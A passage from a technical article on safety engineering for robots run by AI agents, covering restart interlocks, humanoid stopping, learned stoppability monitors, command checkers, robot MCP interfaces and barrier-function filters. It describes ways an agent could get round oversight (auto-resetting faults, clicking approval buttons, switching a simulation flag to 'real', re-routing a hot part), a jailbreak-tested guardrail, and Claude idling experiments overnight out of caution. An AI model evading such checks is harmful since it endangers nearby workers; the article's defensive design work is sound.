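After a stop, the arm must stay still until a person has made sure that it can move safely. The safety controller keeps the stop active even after the hand is withdrawn from the curtain. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, an operator must first clear the intrusion or release the emergency-stop button, then acknowledge the stop before work resumes. ISO 10218-1:2025 defines this start and restart interlock as a safety function.

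A reset only permits the arm to move again. It must not start any movement itself, so a separate start command has to follow. At the bench, the steps after a stop are as follows:

1. The safety controller keeps the stop active, and the robot controller discards the interrupted goal.
2. The person removes their hand, checks the holder and presses the reset button.
3. The safety controller checks that the curtain is clear and that its own circuits have no fault, then releases the stop.
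4. The person presses the start button, and the robot controller accepts new goals from the agent.

The agent must not be able to carry out the reset or the start. If a reset were available as a ROS 2 service, a loop that clears the fault and repeats the command could restart the arm while the person is removing a jammed part. Discarding the old goal also matters because the arm would otherwise resume a movement that the agent planned from an outdated image.

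Both buttons should be physical and wired to the safety controller. Ding and colleagues use an operator screen for the acknowledgement, which is reasonable in a cell run by a conventional controller. A screen is riskier with an agent, because an agent that can operate a computer can also click an on-screen button. The buttons should be placed where the person pressing them can see the whole danger zone and nobody inside it can reach them. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, a trade magazine, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 requires designers to calculate the distance to the reset button, whereas earlier rules only stated that it should be out of reach from the danger zone.

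Pressing two buttons after each of 120 loadings an hour is tiresome, and people may soon do it without looking. If a person can reach through the opening but cannot stand behind the curtain, a designer may be able to justify one button that confirms each loading and releases the next cycle. Its circuit still has to keep reset and start separate after a fault or an emergency stop. Moving the loading point to the slide, outside the arm's reach, avoids most of the presses.

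The agent can still ask a person to press a wired reset button. It could display the message "jam cleared, please press reset" when its camera image is blurred or several seconds old. The person should treat the message as a request and look into the holder before pressing the button.

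## When cutting the power is itself dangerous

Most stops at the bench end with the motors off and the brakes closed. This is harmless because the bench supports the arm and the brakes can hold it. A drone in the air has no such support, so if a stop circuit cut its power ten metres above the floor, the drone would hit the ground 1.4 seconds later at 14 m/s.

Cutting power to an arm that holds a heavy load can also be dangerous. Springs usually close a robot's brakes when the current holding them open stops, but they take time to do so. If the motors lose their torque at once and the brakes grip 100 ms later, a 20 kg casting at the end of an outstretched arm can drop nearly 5 cm, far enough to crush a finger. A designer can make the brakes close before the motors lose torque, or fit a counterbalance, a spring or weight that carries most of the load.

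| Machine | What happens without power | Possible safe state | What that state depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with a heavy load | It sags until the brakes grip | Controlled stop, then brakes, with a counterbalance if needed | Brakes and springs |
| Drone in flight | It falls | Controlled descent | Motors, battery and flight controller until it lands |
| Four-legged robot | It collapses on the spot | Lowering its body to the floor | Motors and controller for a second or two |
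| Walking humanoid | It topples, possibly onto someone | Balanced stance on both feet | Motors, battery, sensors and balance software for as long as it stands |

A closed brake holds without electricity or software, whereas a humanoid can't stay standing once its battery runs out or its balance software crashes. Ding and colleagues call this difference the fail-passive gap. The usual safety methods for machinery assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power, but a walking robot becomes dangerous.

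### A humanoid in a Siemens test cell

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens reported how much of the safety route for a humanoid they could build from conventional parts. Their robot, a Unitree G1 about 1.3 m tall, carried one-inch cubes between two stations in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. A conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

The curtain and an emergency-stop button feed a safety controller, which sends the stop command to the robot by radio. The message uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds a sequence number, a checksum and a time limit, so the receiver can tell if a message is missing, late or corrupted. Ordinary radio equipment can therefore carry it. The external chain consists of certified components, and engineers can assess it with established methods. Ding and colleagues designed it for PL e but have not yet calculated a PFH for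 their own cell.

The certified part ends at the robot. A software controller on the G1's ordinary Linux computer receives the message and tells the walking software to halt in a balanced stance. Nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for that computer or for Unitree's proprietary walking software. In the Siemens emergency-stop example, two contactors performed the stop, and the whole chain reached PL e. The humanoid cell has no contactors and relies on that computer and software instead, so it has no end-to-end PFH. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but the researchers leave the scanner out of the safety argument because its reliability is unknown.

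They tentatively compare the halt to a Category 1 stop, though it seems closer to Category 2 because the power stays on to hold the stance. They leave the classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops internally.

The table gives the time each step takes.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Safety input | 4 to 10 ms |
| Safety controller's program cycle | 15 to 40 ms |
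| Radio message | 30 to 39 ms measured; time limit 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 5 to 20 ms |
| Robot's own stop | 0.3 to 1.0 s |

With the measured radio delay, the longest times add up to 1.12 s, and Ding and colleagues give about 1.1 s as the worst case. If a message arrives just before the time limit expires, the total is 1.27 s. The robot's stopping time makes up most of both totals, so a faster network would hardly reduce them.

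### Twelve interruptions of the radio link

The researchers also tested what the robot does when it loses contact with the safety controller. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired uplink and stopped the safety controller's processor, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s.

The trials show that the robot does not simply carry on with its last command when the link fails, whichever of these four faults is the cause. They say much less about how often a stop would end in a fall. If that probability is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹². Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that the trials leave plausible at 95% confidence:

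p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The results are therefore compatible with a fall in one out of five stops. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need about 300 trials without a fall. That would still give the probability of a fall per stop, not a PFH, which also has to cover failures such as a crashed computer.

All 12 trials tested lost communication. Ding and colleagues also planned trials in which someone crosses the curtain or presses the emergency stop while the robot walks or handles a cube, but they leave those reliability results and the stopping distances to a later study. The slowest of the 12 trials took 1.3 s, longer than the 1.1 s in the timing budget, so a designer should use 1.3 s.

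### How much space the humanoid needs

Ding and colleagues state the ISO 13855 formula for the distance between the curtain and the robot but calculate no result. With the light curtain from the bench, which detects objects of 30 mm, and a total time of 1.1 s, the distance is

S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 mm

This is about 1.9 m, compared with 0.7 m for the bench arm. It also holds only if the robot stays where it is. A humanoid may be walking toward the person when the beam breaks, so the designer adds its speed to the person's. The table is calculated as if the robot keeps its full speed until the end of the stop, which is pessimistic, but nobody has published a braking curve for this cell.

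| Robot's speed toward the person | Distance for 1.1 s | Distance for 1.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.4 m | 2.9 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 3.0 m | 3.5 m |

These distances are large for a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. The integrator would have to mount the curtain well outside the cell or keep the robot's stations away from the open side. If the stop fails and the robot falls toward the person, it covers about another 1.3 m, its own height.

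### Why a stop in mid-step takes longer

A humanoid with both feet on the floor has a wide base and can brake hard. If one foot is in the air, it generally cannot stop immediately, because it first has to put that foot down in the right place and come to rest over it.

A simple pendulum model shows why. To come to rest, the robot must place its foot at the capture point, which lies ahead of its centre of mass by

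x = v × √(h/g)

where v is the walking speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor, x is 27 cm at 1 m/s and 13 cm at 0.5 m/s. If the standing foot reaches only 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the robot can stop without another step only below about 0.37 m/s. A real humanoid can also use its arms and hips, so the numbers are rough.

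Ding and colleagues conclude that the separation distance must be based on the longest stop that begins with the robot on one leg. They also point out that braking harder makes things worse beyond a certain point, because too abrupt a halt can make the robot lose its balance. A bench arm has no such limit, so its designer can fit stronger brakes.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If some states of the robot allow a safe stop and others do not, software could try to tell them apart. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this for a G1 that takes an object from a conveyor cart and carries it away. Three of the Siemens researchers are among the authors. The network estimates

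V(x) = the probability that a stop from state x ends in a stable stance, without a fall or collision on the way

When V drops below a threshold, the monitor starts the stop before the robot gets into a worse position. To train the network, the researchers copied recorded robot states into a simulator, ran the stop from each one and noted the result. They took more samples where the network made mistakes. With 7,339 samples, it recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states, compared with 89.2% for a network trained on 12,564 evenly spaced samples.

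In about 28% of the evenly spaced states in the training data, the simulated stop ended badly, usually because the upper body hit something while the legs stood still. The stop moves both arms to a fixed position regardless of the surroundings. Leaving the arms where they are might prevent many of these collisions, which would probably help more than a better prediction.

The threshold determines which errors the monitor makes, as these simulation results show.

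| Setting | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Medium | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Lenient | 81.5% | 98.9% |

On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones, so it would often have interrupted the work unnecessarily. The reference answers again came from simulated stops, started from states recorded on the real robot. The test therefore shows how well the monitor agrees with the simulator, and only indirectly how well it predicts real falls.

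Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained the stop itself as well as the prediction. One of their two estimators gives the probability that the stop will succeed. The other calculates a danger value from the present state and the next one:

V_t = max(g_t, min(l_t, V_{t+1}))

Here g is positive when the robot is too low or tilts by more than about 46 degrees, and l is positive while it moves faster than 0.1 m/s. A future fall therefore raises the danger value of every moment before it, unless the robot comes to rest first. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimators agree over five readings, which take a tenth of a second. Otherwise the motors just resist movement and soften the fall.

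The stop succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts that started from human movements not used in training. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped between 2 and 3 m/s. In a separate test of 16,161 stops, 797 would have failed. The rule wrongly approved 31 of those, but also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. Using the rule would therefore increase falls from 797 to 2,288, though the motors would soften the impact in nearly all of them. Whether people nearby would be safer depends on how much gentler these falls are, which the researchers did not measure. They call their fall controller intentionally simple.

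Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials on a real G1. The most difficult movement failed in 28 of 30 trials, and the three easiest failed in 5 of 90. The researchers did not record the robot's pose in these trials and inferred the failures from the estimators' own output, so the counts are uncertain. They are still relevant to the Siemens trials, because a robot that falls in one stop out of 18, the rate for the three easiest movements, has a 50% chance of completing 12 trials without a fall.

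### Why a prediction has no PFH

Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor that recognises more than 99% of unsafe states meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. Missing 0.62% of unsafe states corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 160, and SIL 2 requires a factor above 100.

The argument fails because that factor applies to protection that acts rarely, and this monitor has to check the robot's state continuously. If the robot entered an unsafe state only once an hour, the monitor would miss one about every 160 hours, whereas SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

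The percentage also depends on the floor. When the researchers increased the friction of the simulated floor, the share of unsafe states that the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet no longer slid slightly and the robot tipped over them. An agent could trigger this systematic error with a one-sentence instruction to cross a rubber mat. The computer that runs the monitor and the software that carries out the stop have no failure data either. In their August paper, Ding and colleagues accept that such monitors can reduce the risk but write that the monitors alone do not support a certifiable PFH.

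The monitor can still be useful as an addition, but each false alarm that stops a walking humanoid creates another chance of a fall. At the bench, a needless stop only delays the work.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

Existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover the hazards of robots that balance actively, according to BSI. IEEE (2025) warned that separate committees could produce conflicting requirements unless they first agreed on how to classify humanoids.

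ISO 25785-1, which ISO lists as a committee draft under consultation, is meant to close the gap. The draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, with legs or wheels and any number of arms, in workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes airborne robots, machines that people ride or wear, robots that move only under an operator's direct control, and dangerous loads such as molten metal. A second part will address integrating the robots into a workplace, so the first will not cover how to lay out a cell like the one at Siemens.

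ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, told ZDNet Korea that the target for publication is about May 2028. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, describes the steps after the first draft as committee review, a wider ISO vote and final approval. DIN has begun a parallel project to adopt the text as a European and German standard.

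Manufacturers might not wait for the standard. Koetsier (2026) predicts in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that humanoids will leave their safety cages within 18 months of October 2026, at about the time the standard is due. Sipes notes that until the standard appears, the companies that deploy humanoids bear the risk of injury and damage from falls.

### What buyers can require now

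A fence is the most dependable measure because it works whatever the robot's software does. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that Agility's humanoids already work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. The fence has to withstand a falling robot. A light curtain cannot stop a falling robot, so a cell with an open side also needs a fall zone, a marked area that people keep out of while the robot is standing or walking. Measured from the farthest point the robot can reach before it stops, the zone should extend at least the robot's height, including raised arms and any load. An overhead safety line can make the zone smaller.

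Heavier robots also release more energy when they fall, and some humanoids now weigh around 90 kg. An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases about 700 J. A 35 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 m releases about 240 J, which is still roughly 40 times the collision energy of the bench arm at full speed. A buyer who doesn't need legs can avoid most of this risk by choosing a wheeled base with the battery mounted low. The 80 kg humanoid from the German maker Neura is supposed to collapse onto itself if it cannot recover its balance. A buyer should ask to see this tested while the robot is holding a load.

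Lower speed shortens the stop and makes a fall less likely. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend at most 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). Most of the figures the article quotes concern performance, such as succeeding in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes a new international test standard that also measures performance, in this case how well legged robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. Buyers can ask for these results, but they should also ask for the longest measured stopping time with the robot on one leg, at full load and on their own type of floor.

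On a robot like the G1, whose onboard computer has no safety rating, the speed limit is only a software setting that a program written by the agent may be able to raise. The buyer should therefore size the fence and fall zone for the highest speed the robot can physically reach.

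## Checking the agent's commands before they reach the robot

The light curtain at the bench stops the arm when a hand comes in, but not when the agent drives the gripper into the camera mount or puts a hot part in the tray. It also can't prevent needless stops, such as those that occur when the agent's program repeatedly exceeds the monitored speed limit. The safety controller stops the arm each time, which wears the contactors, and somebody has to press reset. A command checker, the software between the agent and the robot controller, can intercept such commands before the arm moves.

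Every command the agent can use to move the robot must pass through the checker. If the agent only calls prewritten skills, checking the tool calls is enough. If it writes programs, the checker must also check the commands those programs send. With a vision-language-action model, the checker must inspect the stream of joint targets. The ROS 2 network permissions must also stop the agent from sending messages that bypass the checker.

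### A short list of typed actions

An agent that can publish to the arm's joint topic can request any movement the arm is capable of. A typed action allows much less, because it has a name and a fixed set of fields that each accept only certain values. The "place part" action at the bench could be defined as follows.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Part | A number from the stock list |
| Destination | Tray A, tray B or cooling rack |
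| Speed in mm/s | A whole number from 50 to 1,000 |
| Image time | The time of the camera image the agent used |

The integrator stores the coordinates of the trays and the rack, so the agent cannot send the arm to "the next table". The checker rejects any call with an unknown field or a missing value.

Developers in the ROS community have started to build layers that check an agent's commands before they reach the robot. ros2_lingua, a July 2026 project listed on the Open Robotics forum, registers the robot's actions so that a language model can call only those that exist. In *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a developer describes a program that compares each request with the device's declared capabilities before anything reaches the hardware. He ran it with four to five language models on a ROS 2 mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum cleaner. The device's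 own safety function runs underneath the program and does not depend on the model.

### Ranges and units

ROS programs conventionally use metres and radians. If the agent sends a distance of 500 in millimetres, a range check catches the error because no arm reaches 500 metres. An angle sent in degrees is harder to catch. A 2-degree turn is barely visible, but the robot would read the value as 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, and most robot joints can turn that far. The field's name should therefore include the unit, and the checker should also limit how far a joint may move in one step.

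How a programmer writes the check also matters. Computers represent the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. The value therefore passes a check that rejects speeds above 1,000 but fails one that accepts only speeds between 50 and 1,000. *Proposal*, a developer's post on the Open Robotics forum, suggests a machine-readable contract with limits on velocity, acceleration and effort, and a set of tests that includes malformed messages. The developer wants to make claims about such limits testable, but does not claim that passing the tests makes a robot safe.

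When a value is too high, the checker can reject the command or reduce the value. Reducing it can change where the robot ends up. If a program commands 1 m/s for five seconds and the checker cuts the speed to 0.4 m/s, the robot travels two metres instead of five, and the rest of the program starts from the wrong place. For a planned path, the checker can avoid this by giving the robot more time to follow the same path. In either case, it should report the change to the agent.

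### A simulated dry run

A command can make the robot hit something even when every number in it is in range. The checker can run the command in a simulator first and look for collisions, overloaded joints and movements outside the workspace. In Project Fetch, this would have caught the command that sent the robot towards the other team's table, if the simulator had included the table.

Like the motion planner, a dry run accounts only for obstacles in the stored model, so it misses a toolbox that someone has just put on the bench. If a program chooses between several movements based on camera images, each movement needs its own dry run, because a single run tests only the branch the program took.

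Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes a library, supported by Amazon Web Services, in which the same agent code runs a simulated or a real arm. The simulator is the default, and changing one argument to "real" moves the physical robot. The program that passed the test is therefore the one that runs on the robot. But if the agent writes the code, it can also write that argument. The checker should set the argument instead, and before the real run it should compare the program's checksum with the checksum from the dry run.

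### Rules about objects and places

Some rules limit where the gripper may take a part or release it. For example, a part from the oven may go only to the cooling rack, or the gripper may open only above a tray. To enforce a rule like the first, the checker has to remember where each part came from, because the latest command doesn't contain that information.

In *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, the maintainer of URML, a language for describing what a robot should do, argues for checking a whole plan before the robot starts. He writes that a limit at the device catches the fifth action of a bad plan after the robot has already carried out the first four. Checking the whole plan works when the agent commits to one in advance. An agent that chooses each step after seeing a new image has no complete plan to check, so the checker must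 apply the same rules at every step.

A developer who maintains software for attacking robot policies in simulation replied to him, warning that such a layer must be tested by observing the robot's resulting movement, not by the text the layer reads. The developer has no results from real hardware.

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), checks whole plans against rules of this kind. People write general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model, which the user's prompt does not reach, combines them with the robot's current map and turns them into formulas of temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. For the bench, one formula might be

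G (part is hot → ¬ part goes to tray)

In the formulas, G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". A conventional program then checks the agent's plan against the formulas. If the plan violates one, the program looks for a plan that satisfies them all and stays as close as possible to what the user wanted.

The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Without RoboGuard, the robot executed 92% of the unsafe plans. With it, the robot executed fewer than 2.5% of them and still carried out safe plans as well as before. Up to one in 40 unsafe plans could still get through, and the earlier arithmetic for a filter shows how quickly such a share adds up over a working day. The comparison with the formulas is exact, so the likely errors are in the steps before it. For example, if the map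 lists a hot part as an ordinary one, the formula above permits the tray.

### Approval by a person

The checker should request approval only for actions on a fixed list, so that requests stay rare enough for people to keep reading them. At the bench, this list could include the first run of any program the agent has written and any attempt to pick up an object missing from the stock list. It should also include a third attempt at an action that has failed twice, because repeating a failed action often makes matters worse.

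The approval request should show the object, the destination, the simulated path and the age of the camera image. Approval covers that exact command for a short time. If the agent changes the speed or the destination, the checker requires a new approval. Like the reset button, the approval button must be outside the agent's control.

ROBIN's *ROS4HRI Alignment* documents a ROS 2 system in which an operator accepts, rejects or adjusts the AI's recommendations before the system applies any parameter. A process engineer sets the targets and tolerances beforehand. This division is sensible because the operator approving a change under time pressure does not also decide how large a change may be.

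An agent can also decide for itself when to ask for confirmation, but the results are less predictable. QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, let Claude run experiments on a laser overnight. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of several such trials by the technology company noze, Claude often waited for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle all night. The QuEra team preferred this to too little caution. With a fixed list, the team could have decided in advance which steps needed no confirmation.

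### When a command lapses

A command can wait in a queue while the network recovers from a fault, then reach the arm after the bench has changed. The checker prevents this by giving each command an expiry time. ROS 2's lifespan setting discards old messages, but it counts from publication, so if the agent spent eight seconds on its reply, those seconds are left out. The checker should instead measure a command's age from the time of the camera image, and reject the command if that time is missing or in the future.

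A fixed limit of three seconds would reject most commands from an agent that takes eight seconds to produce one. The integrator can instead have the vision software check, just before the arm moves, that the part and the tray are still within a few millimetres of where the agent saw them. Neither method protects a hand that reaches in afterwards, so the light curtain is still necessary.

Commands that set a speed need a much shorter time limit. If the robot controller receives no new speed for 100 ms, it should brake. If the agent's computer freezes while the arm is moving at 1 m/s, the arm travels 100 mm before it begins to slow down. The time limit does not stop a program that keeps sending the same wrong speed, so the checker should also cap the total length of a movement.

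### What ROS MCP servers expose

Many developers connect agents to robots through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created in 2024 so that agents can find and call software tools. *ROS MCP Server* (version 3.1.2, September 2026) turns a robot's ROS interface into such tools. It uses rosbridge, a program that passes ROS messages to outside software, and needs no changes to the robot's code. The agent can look up which topics, services and actions exist, including ones the manufacturer defined. It can then publish messages, call services and actions, and set parameters.

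In one demonstration, the developers connected Claude to a production industrial robot and gave it only the technician's manuals. Claude found the robot's custom interfaces, tested the gripper and reported the cause of an anomaly. This is useful for maintenance, but at the bench the same search would find the joint topic, the service that clears faults and the planner's speed setting alongside the "place object" skill. The developers list permissions among the features they would welcome from contributors, so an integrator has to add the restrictions separately.

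*Amazing ROS 2 MCP* connects to ROS 2 directly, without rosbridge. Its developer describes three basic safety controls: a dry-run mode, velocity clamping (which reduces speeds above a set limit) and blocked topics. He does not state whether they are on by default, so an integrator should test each one before connecting a real arm. A list of blocked topics also protects less than a list of permitted actions, because if a new driver adds a topic, the agent can use it until somebody blocks it.

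### The Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it began with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute. MHS places the limits in the driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. Each driver offers simple "read" and "write" commands, for example to read or set a temperature. Agents reach the driver through MCP, a command line or code that they write.

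The user describes the device in plain-language tags, either by writing them or by answering an agent's questions. The driver uses these tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a manufacturer limiting the speeds and angles of a heavy arm. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), MHS enforces the limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. The driver is a good place for numerical limits because programs the agent writes also have to go through it.

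A person who describes a device's limits in words may get them wrong, for example by giving the weight of an arm without its gripper or remembering the top speed of an older model. An engineer should check every number in the reference file against the manual before an agent uses the device.

The only published test of the blocking itself comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where an agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robot arm. According to noze, the researchers created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked execution in all six cases before any device moved. All six faults involved equipment that was not ready, so the test did not include a harmful command to equipment that was working normally, which is a harder case for a checker.

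*Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) describes a case from Genentech's trial in which Claude was measuring out a protein solution that foams easily. When bubbles caused an error, Claude mistook this for a software fault and retried in the same place, which produced more foam. Each attempt was an ordinary command with ordinary values. After the experts explained the cause and told Claude to move to a clean well, it did so for the rest of the run.

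QuEra instead used MHS to let Claude experiment on a laser system and write a program that restores the laser's frequency after a disturbance. The finished program runs without the agent. It succeeded in 695 of 700 trials across seven types of disturbance and correctly reported failure in the other five. It also recovered from all 43 disturbances that occurred on their own during the trial. Such a program is much easier to check than live commands, because engineers can read and test it once instead of judging a new command every few seconds. However, a result on a laser provides little evidence about a robot arm next to a person.

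Anthropic acknowledges that Claude learns about the physical world from text and images, and that its spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. MHS does not yet work with devices that lack a programming interface, and Anthropic is still building safety evaluations with its partners. On 29 August, noze found no public specification, conformance tests or written security model. Anthropic plans to open-source the standard after the preview.

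| Interface | What the agent can reach | Limits on commands |
|---|---|---|
| *ROS MCP Server* | Topics, services, actions and parameters that it discovers | Permissions still on the list of desired features |
| *Amazing ROS 2 MCP* | Topics, services and actions that it discovers | Dry run, velocity clamping, blocked topics |
| MHS | The read and write commands of each driver | Device limits from the reference file, which the driver enforces |

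Neither ROS server comes with rules about objects and places, and Genentech's foam shows that device limits do not replace such rules. A supplier can add a check above the driver. In an example from Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, somebody has left a container in the wrong slot. Claude uses MHS to prescribe a recovery, and Automata's own software assesses that recovery.

### Run-time assurance

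Run-time assurance backs up a complex controller, which engineers can rarely verify completely, with a simple one that they often can. The complex controller normally operates the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which it could no longer recover.

At the bench, the agent and the motion planner are the complex part, and the simple controller only brakes. If the arm moves towards a fixed post at 1 m/s, the monitor must take over at least 200 mm before the post, the same margin as for the limit on the arm's workspace. At half that speed, with the same braking force, about 63 mm is enough. However bad the agent's plan is, whether the arm stops before the post depends only on the monitor, its measurements and the brakes.

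This kind of switch lets the arm run at full speed and then stops it completely. A control barrier function slows the arm gradually instead.

### A control barrier function in one dimension

Let d be the distance between the gripper and a person who is standing still, d_min the smallest distance allowed, and v the speed at which the gripper approaches. The barrier function is the remaining margin:

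h = d − d_min

The arm is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter allows the margin to shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ determines how late the arm slows down. Because the gripper approaches at speed v, dh/dt equals −v, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ γ(d − d_min)

With γ = 2 per second and d_min = 0.25 m, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s from a distance of 0.75 m, at up to 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m, and not at all from 0.25 m. If it always moves at the limit, the margin after t seconds is the starting margin multiplied by e^(−γt), which shrinks but never reaches zero.

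The arm must also be able to brake hard enough to stay within the limit. To follow the limit from 1 m/s, it has to decelerate at γv, or 2 m/s², and the bench arm can manage about 3.3 m/s². If an engineer set γ to 5, the arm would need 5 m/s² and would overshoot the limit.

If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the margin shrinks at v + 1.6, and the limit becomes

v ≤ γ(d − d_min) − 1.6

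When the person is walking, the arm may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s at a distance of 1.25 m and must stop at 1.05 m. Any closer, the limit is negative, so the arm must back away. If a person standing 0.75 m from an arm approaching at 1 m/s suddenly starts walking, the limit drops at once from 1 m/s to −0.6 m/s. The arm needs about half a second to slow down and reverse, and during that time it exceeds the limit even though the formula and the software are correct.

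### Separation limits inside the motion controller

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built a more realistic filter for a UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. They compared it with a conventional speed limit, which finds the highest speed v that still satisfies

d − d_min = (v + v_h)T + v²/(2a) + v_h v/a

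Here v_h is the person's walking speed, T the reaction time and a the arm's deceleration. The right-hand side adds the same walking, reaction and braking distances as in speed and separation monitoring. The table uses the researchers' values of v_h = 1.6 m/s, T = 0.15 s and a = 2.5 m/s², with a minimum distance of 0.25 m.

| Distance to the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
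| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.31 m/s |
| 0.49 m | 0 |

This limit is calculated as if the person were always walking towards the arm, so it often slows or stops the arm unnecessarily. Parma and colleagues use a camera to estimate the person's actual speed and acceleration. Their barrier function predicts how close the arm and the person would get if the arm began to stop now. The controller repeats this calculation 500 times a second and keeps the predicted distance above 0.25 m. They tested one version that lets the arm leave its path freely to avoid the person, and another that slows the arm along its path and lets it deviate only within set bounds.

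The simulated arm repeated a pick-and-place route for 15,000 seconds, and each controller received the same recording of human movements.

| Controller | Rounds completed | Points on the route reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% |
| Barrier function, limited deviation | 789 | 92.91% |

The version with bounded deviation completed 19 times as many rounds as the conventional one but missed about one point in 14. The version without bounds was even faster, but it swung into the operator's workspace. On the real arm, the average deviation from the path was 1.1 cm with bounds and 2.3 cm without.

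The researchers write that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but their recordings of a real test show that the predicted distance was sometimes below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not reverse quickly enough. They suggest a larger minimum distance than the 0.25 m they chose, which is about half of what DGUV's example for a camera system adds for a person's reach and for measurement errors.

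The software ran in Python on a desktop processor. It failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of its 2 ms cycles, or about seven times an hour, and the controller then repeated its previous command. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels only 2 mm in 2 ms, so a single miss does no harm, but nothing in the design guarantees that misses stay rare on a busy computer. Parma and colleagues give no rate of dangerous failures for the camera or the computer. Their filter makes the arm more productive around people, but the arm still needs a safety function that can stop it without relying on the filter.

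### Three commands at the bench

Suppose the bench has all these layers, including a camera that estimates the person's distance. The agent first commands the arm to place part 12 in tray A at 500 mm/s. The part came from the raw stock, the camera image is 1.4 seconds old, and the vision software confirms that the part and the tray are still in place. The simulated path is clear, and the person is two metres away. The checker accepts the command unchanged.

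The agent then asks for the next part at 1,000 mm/s, but the person has come back and is standing one metre from the gripper. Using the conventional speed limit from the table, the checker lowers the speed to 560 mm/s, keeps the path and tells the agent. If the safety controller monitors a limit of 600 mm/s whenever somebody is near, the lower speed also avoids a needless stop.

Finally, the agent asks the arm to place part 14 in tray A at 300 mm/s. The speed is moderate, the path is clear, and the part has the expected weight. But part 14 has just come out of an oven and could burn the person who takes finished parts from tray A by hand. No numerical limit covers this hazard. The checker rejects the command because it recorded that the arm picked up the part from the oven, and under its rules, parts from the oven must go to the cooling rack for 20 minutes.

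The rule has to apply to the part for the full 20 minutes, wherever it is moved. Otherwise the agent could respond to the rejection by putting the part on the rack, picking it up again ten seconds later and placing it in the tray. The checker would still fail if a colleague carried the hot part from the oven to the holder by hand, because it would record the holder as the part's origin and accept the command. Only a temperature measurement would reveal the error.

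### What the checker may count for in a safety argument

A checker on an ordinary computer has no Performance Level. Nobody has shown a PFH for its processor, operating system and camera, and its rules can cause systematic failures. IEC 61508 also bars designers from claiming a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that was not built as a safety-related system, and even a claim of 10⁻⁵ needs supporting evidence. PL e requires a rate at least a hundred times lower than that.

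The checker may count as a measure against damage, lost material and needless stops, with its logs and test results as evidence. It also makes hazardous commands rarer, but the designer should not use this to lower the light curtain's required Performance Level, for the same reason that the agent's usual caution doesn't justify lowering it.

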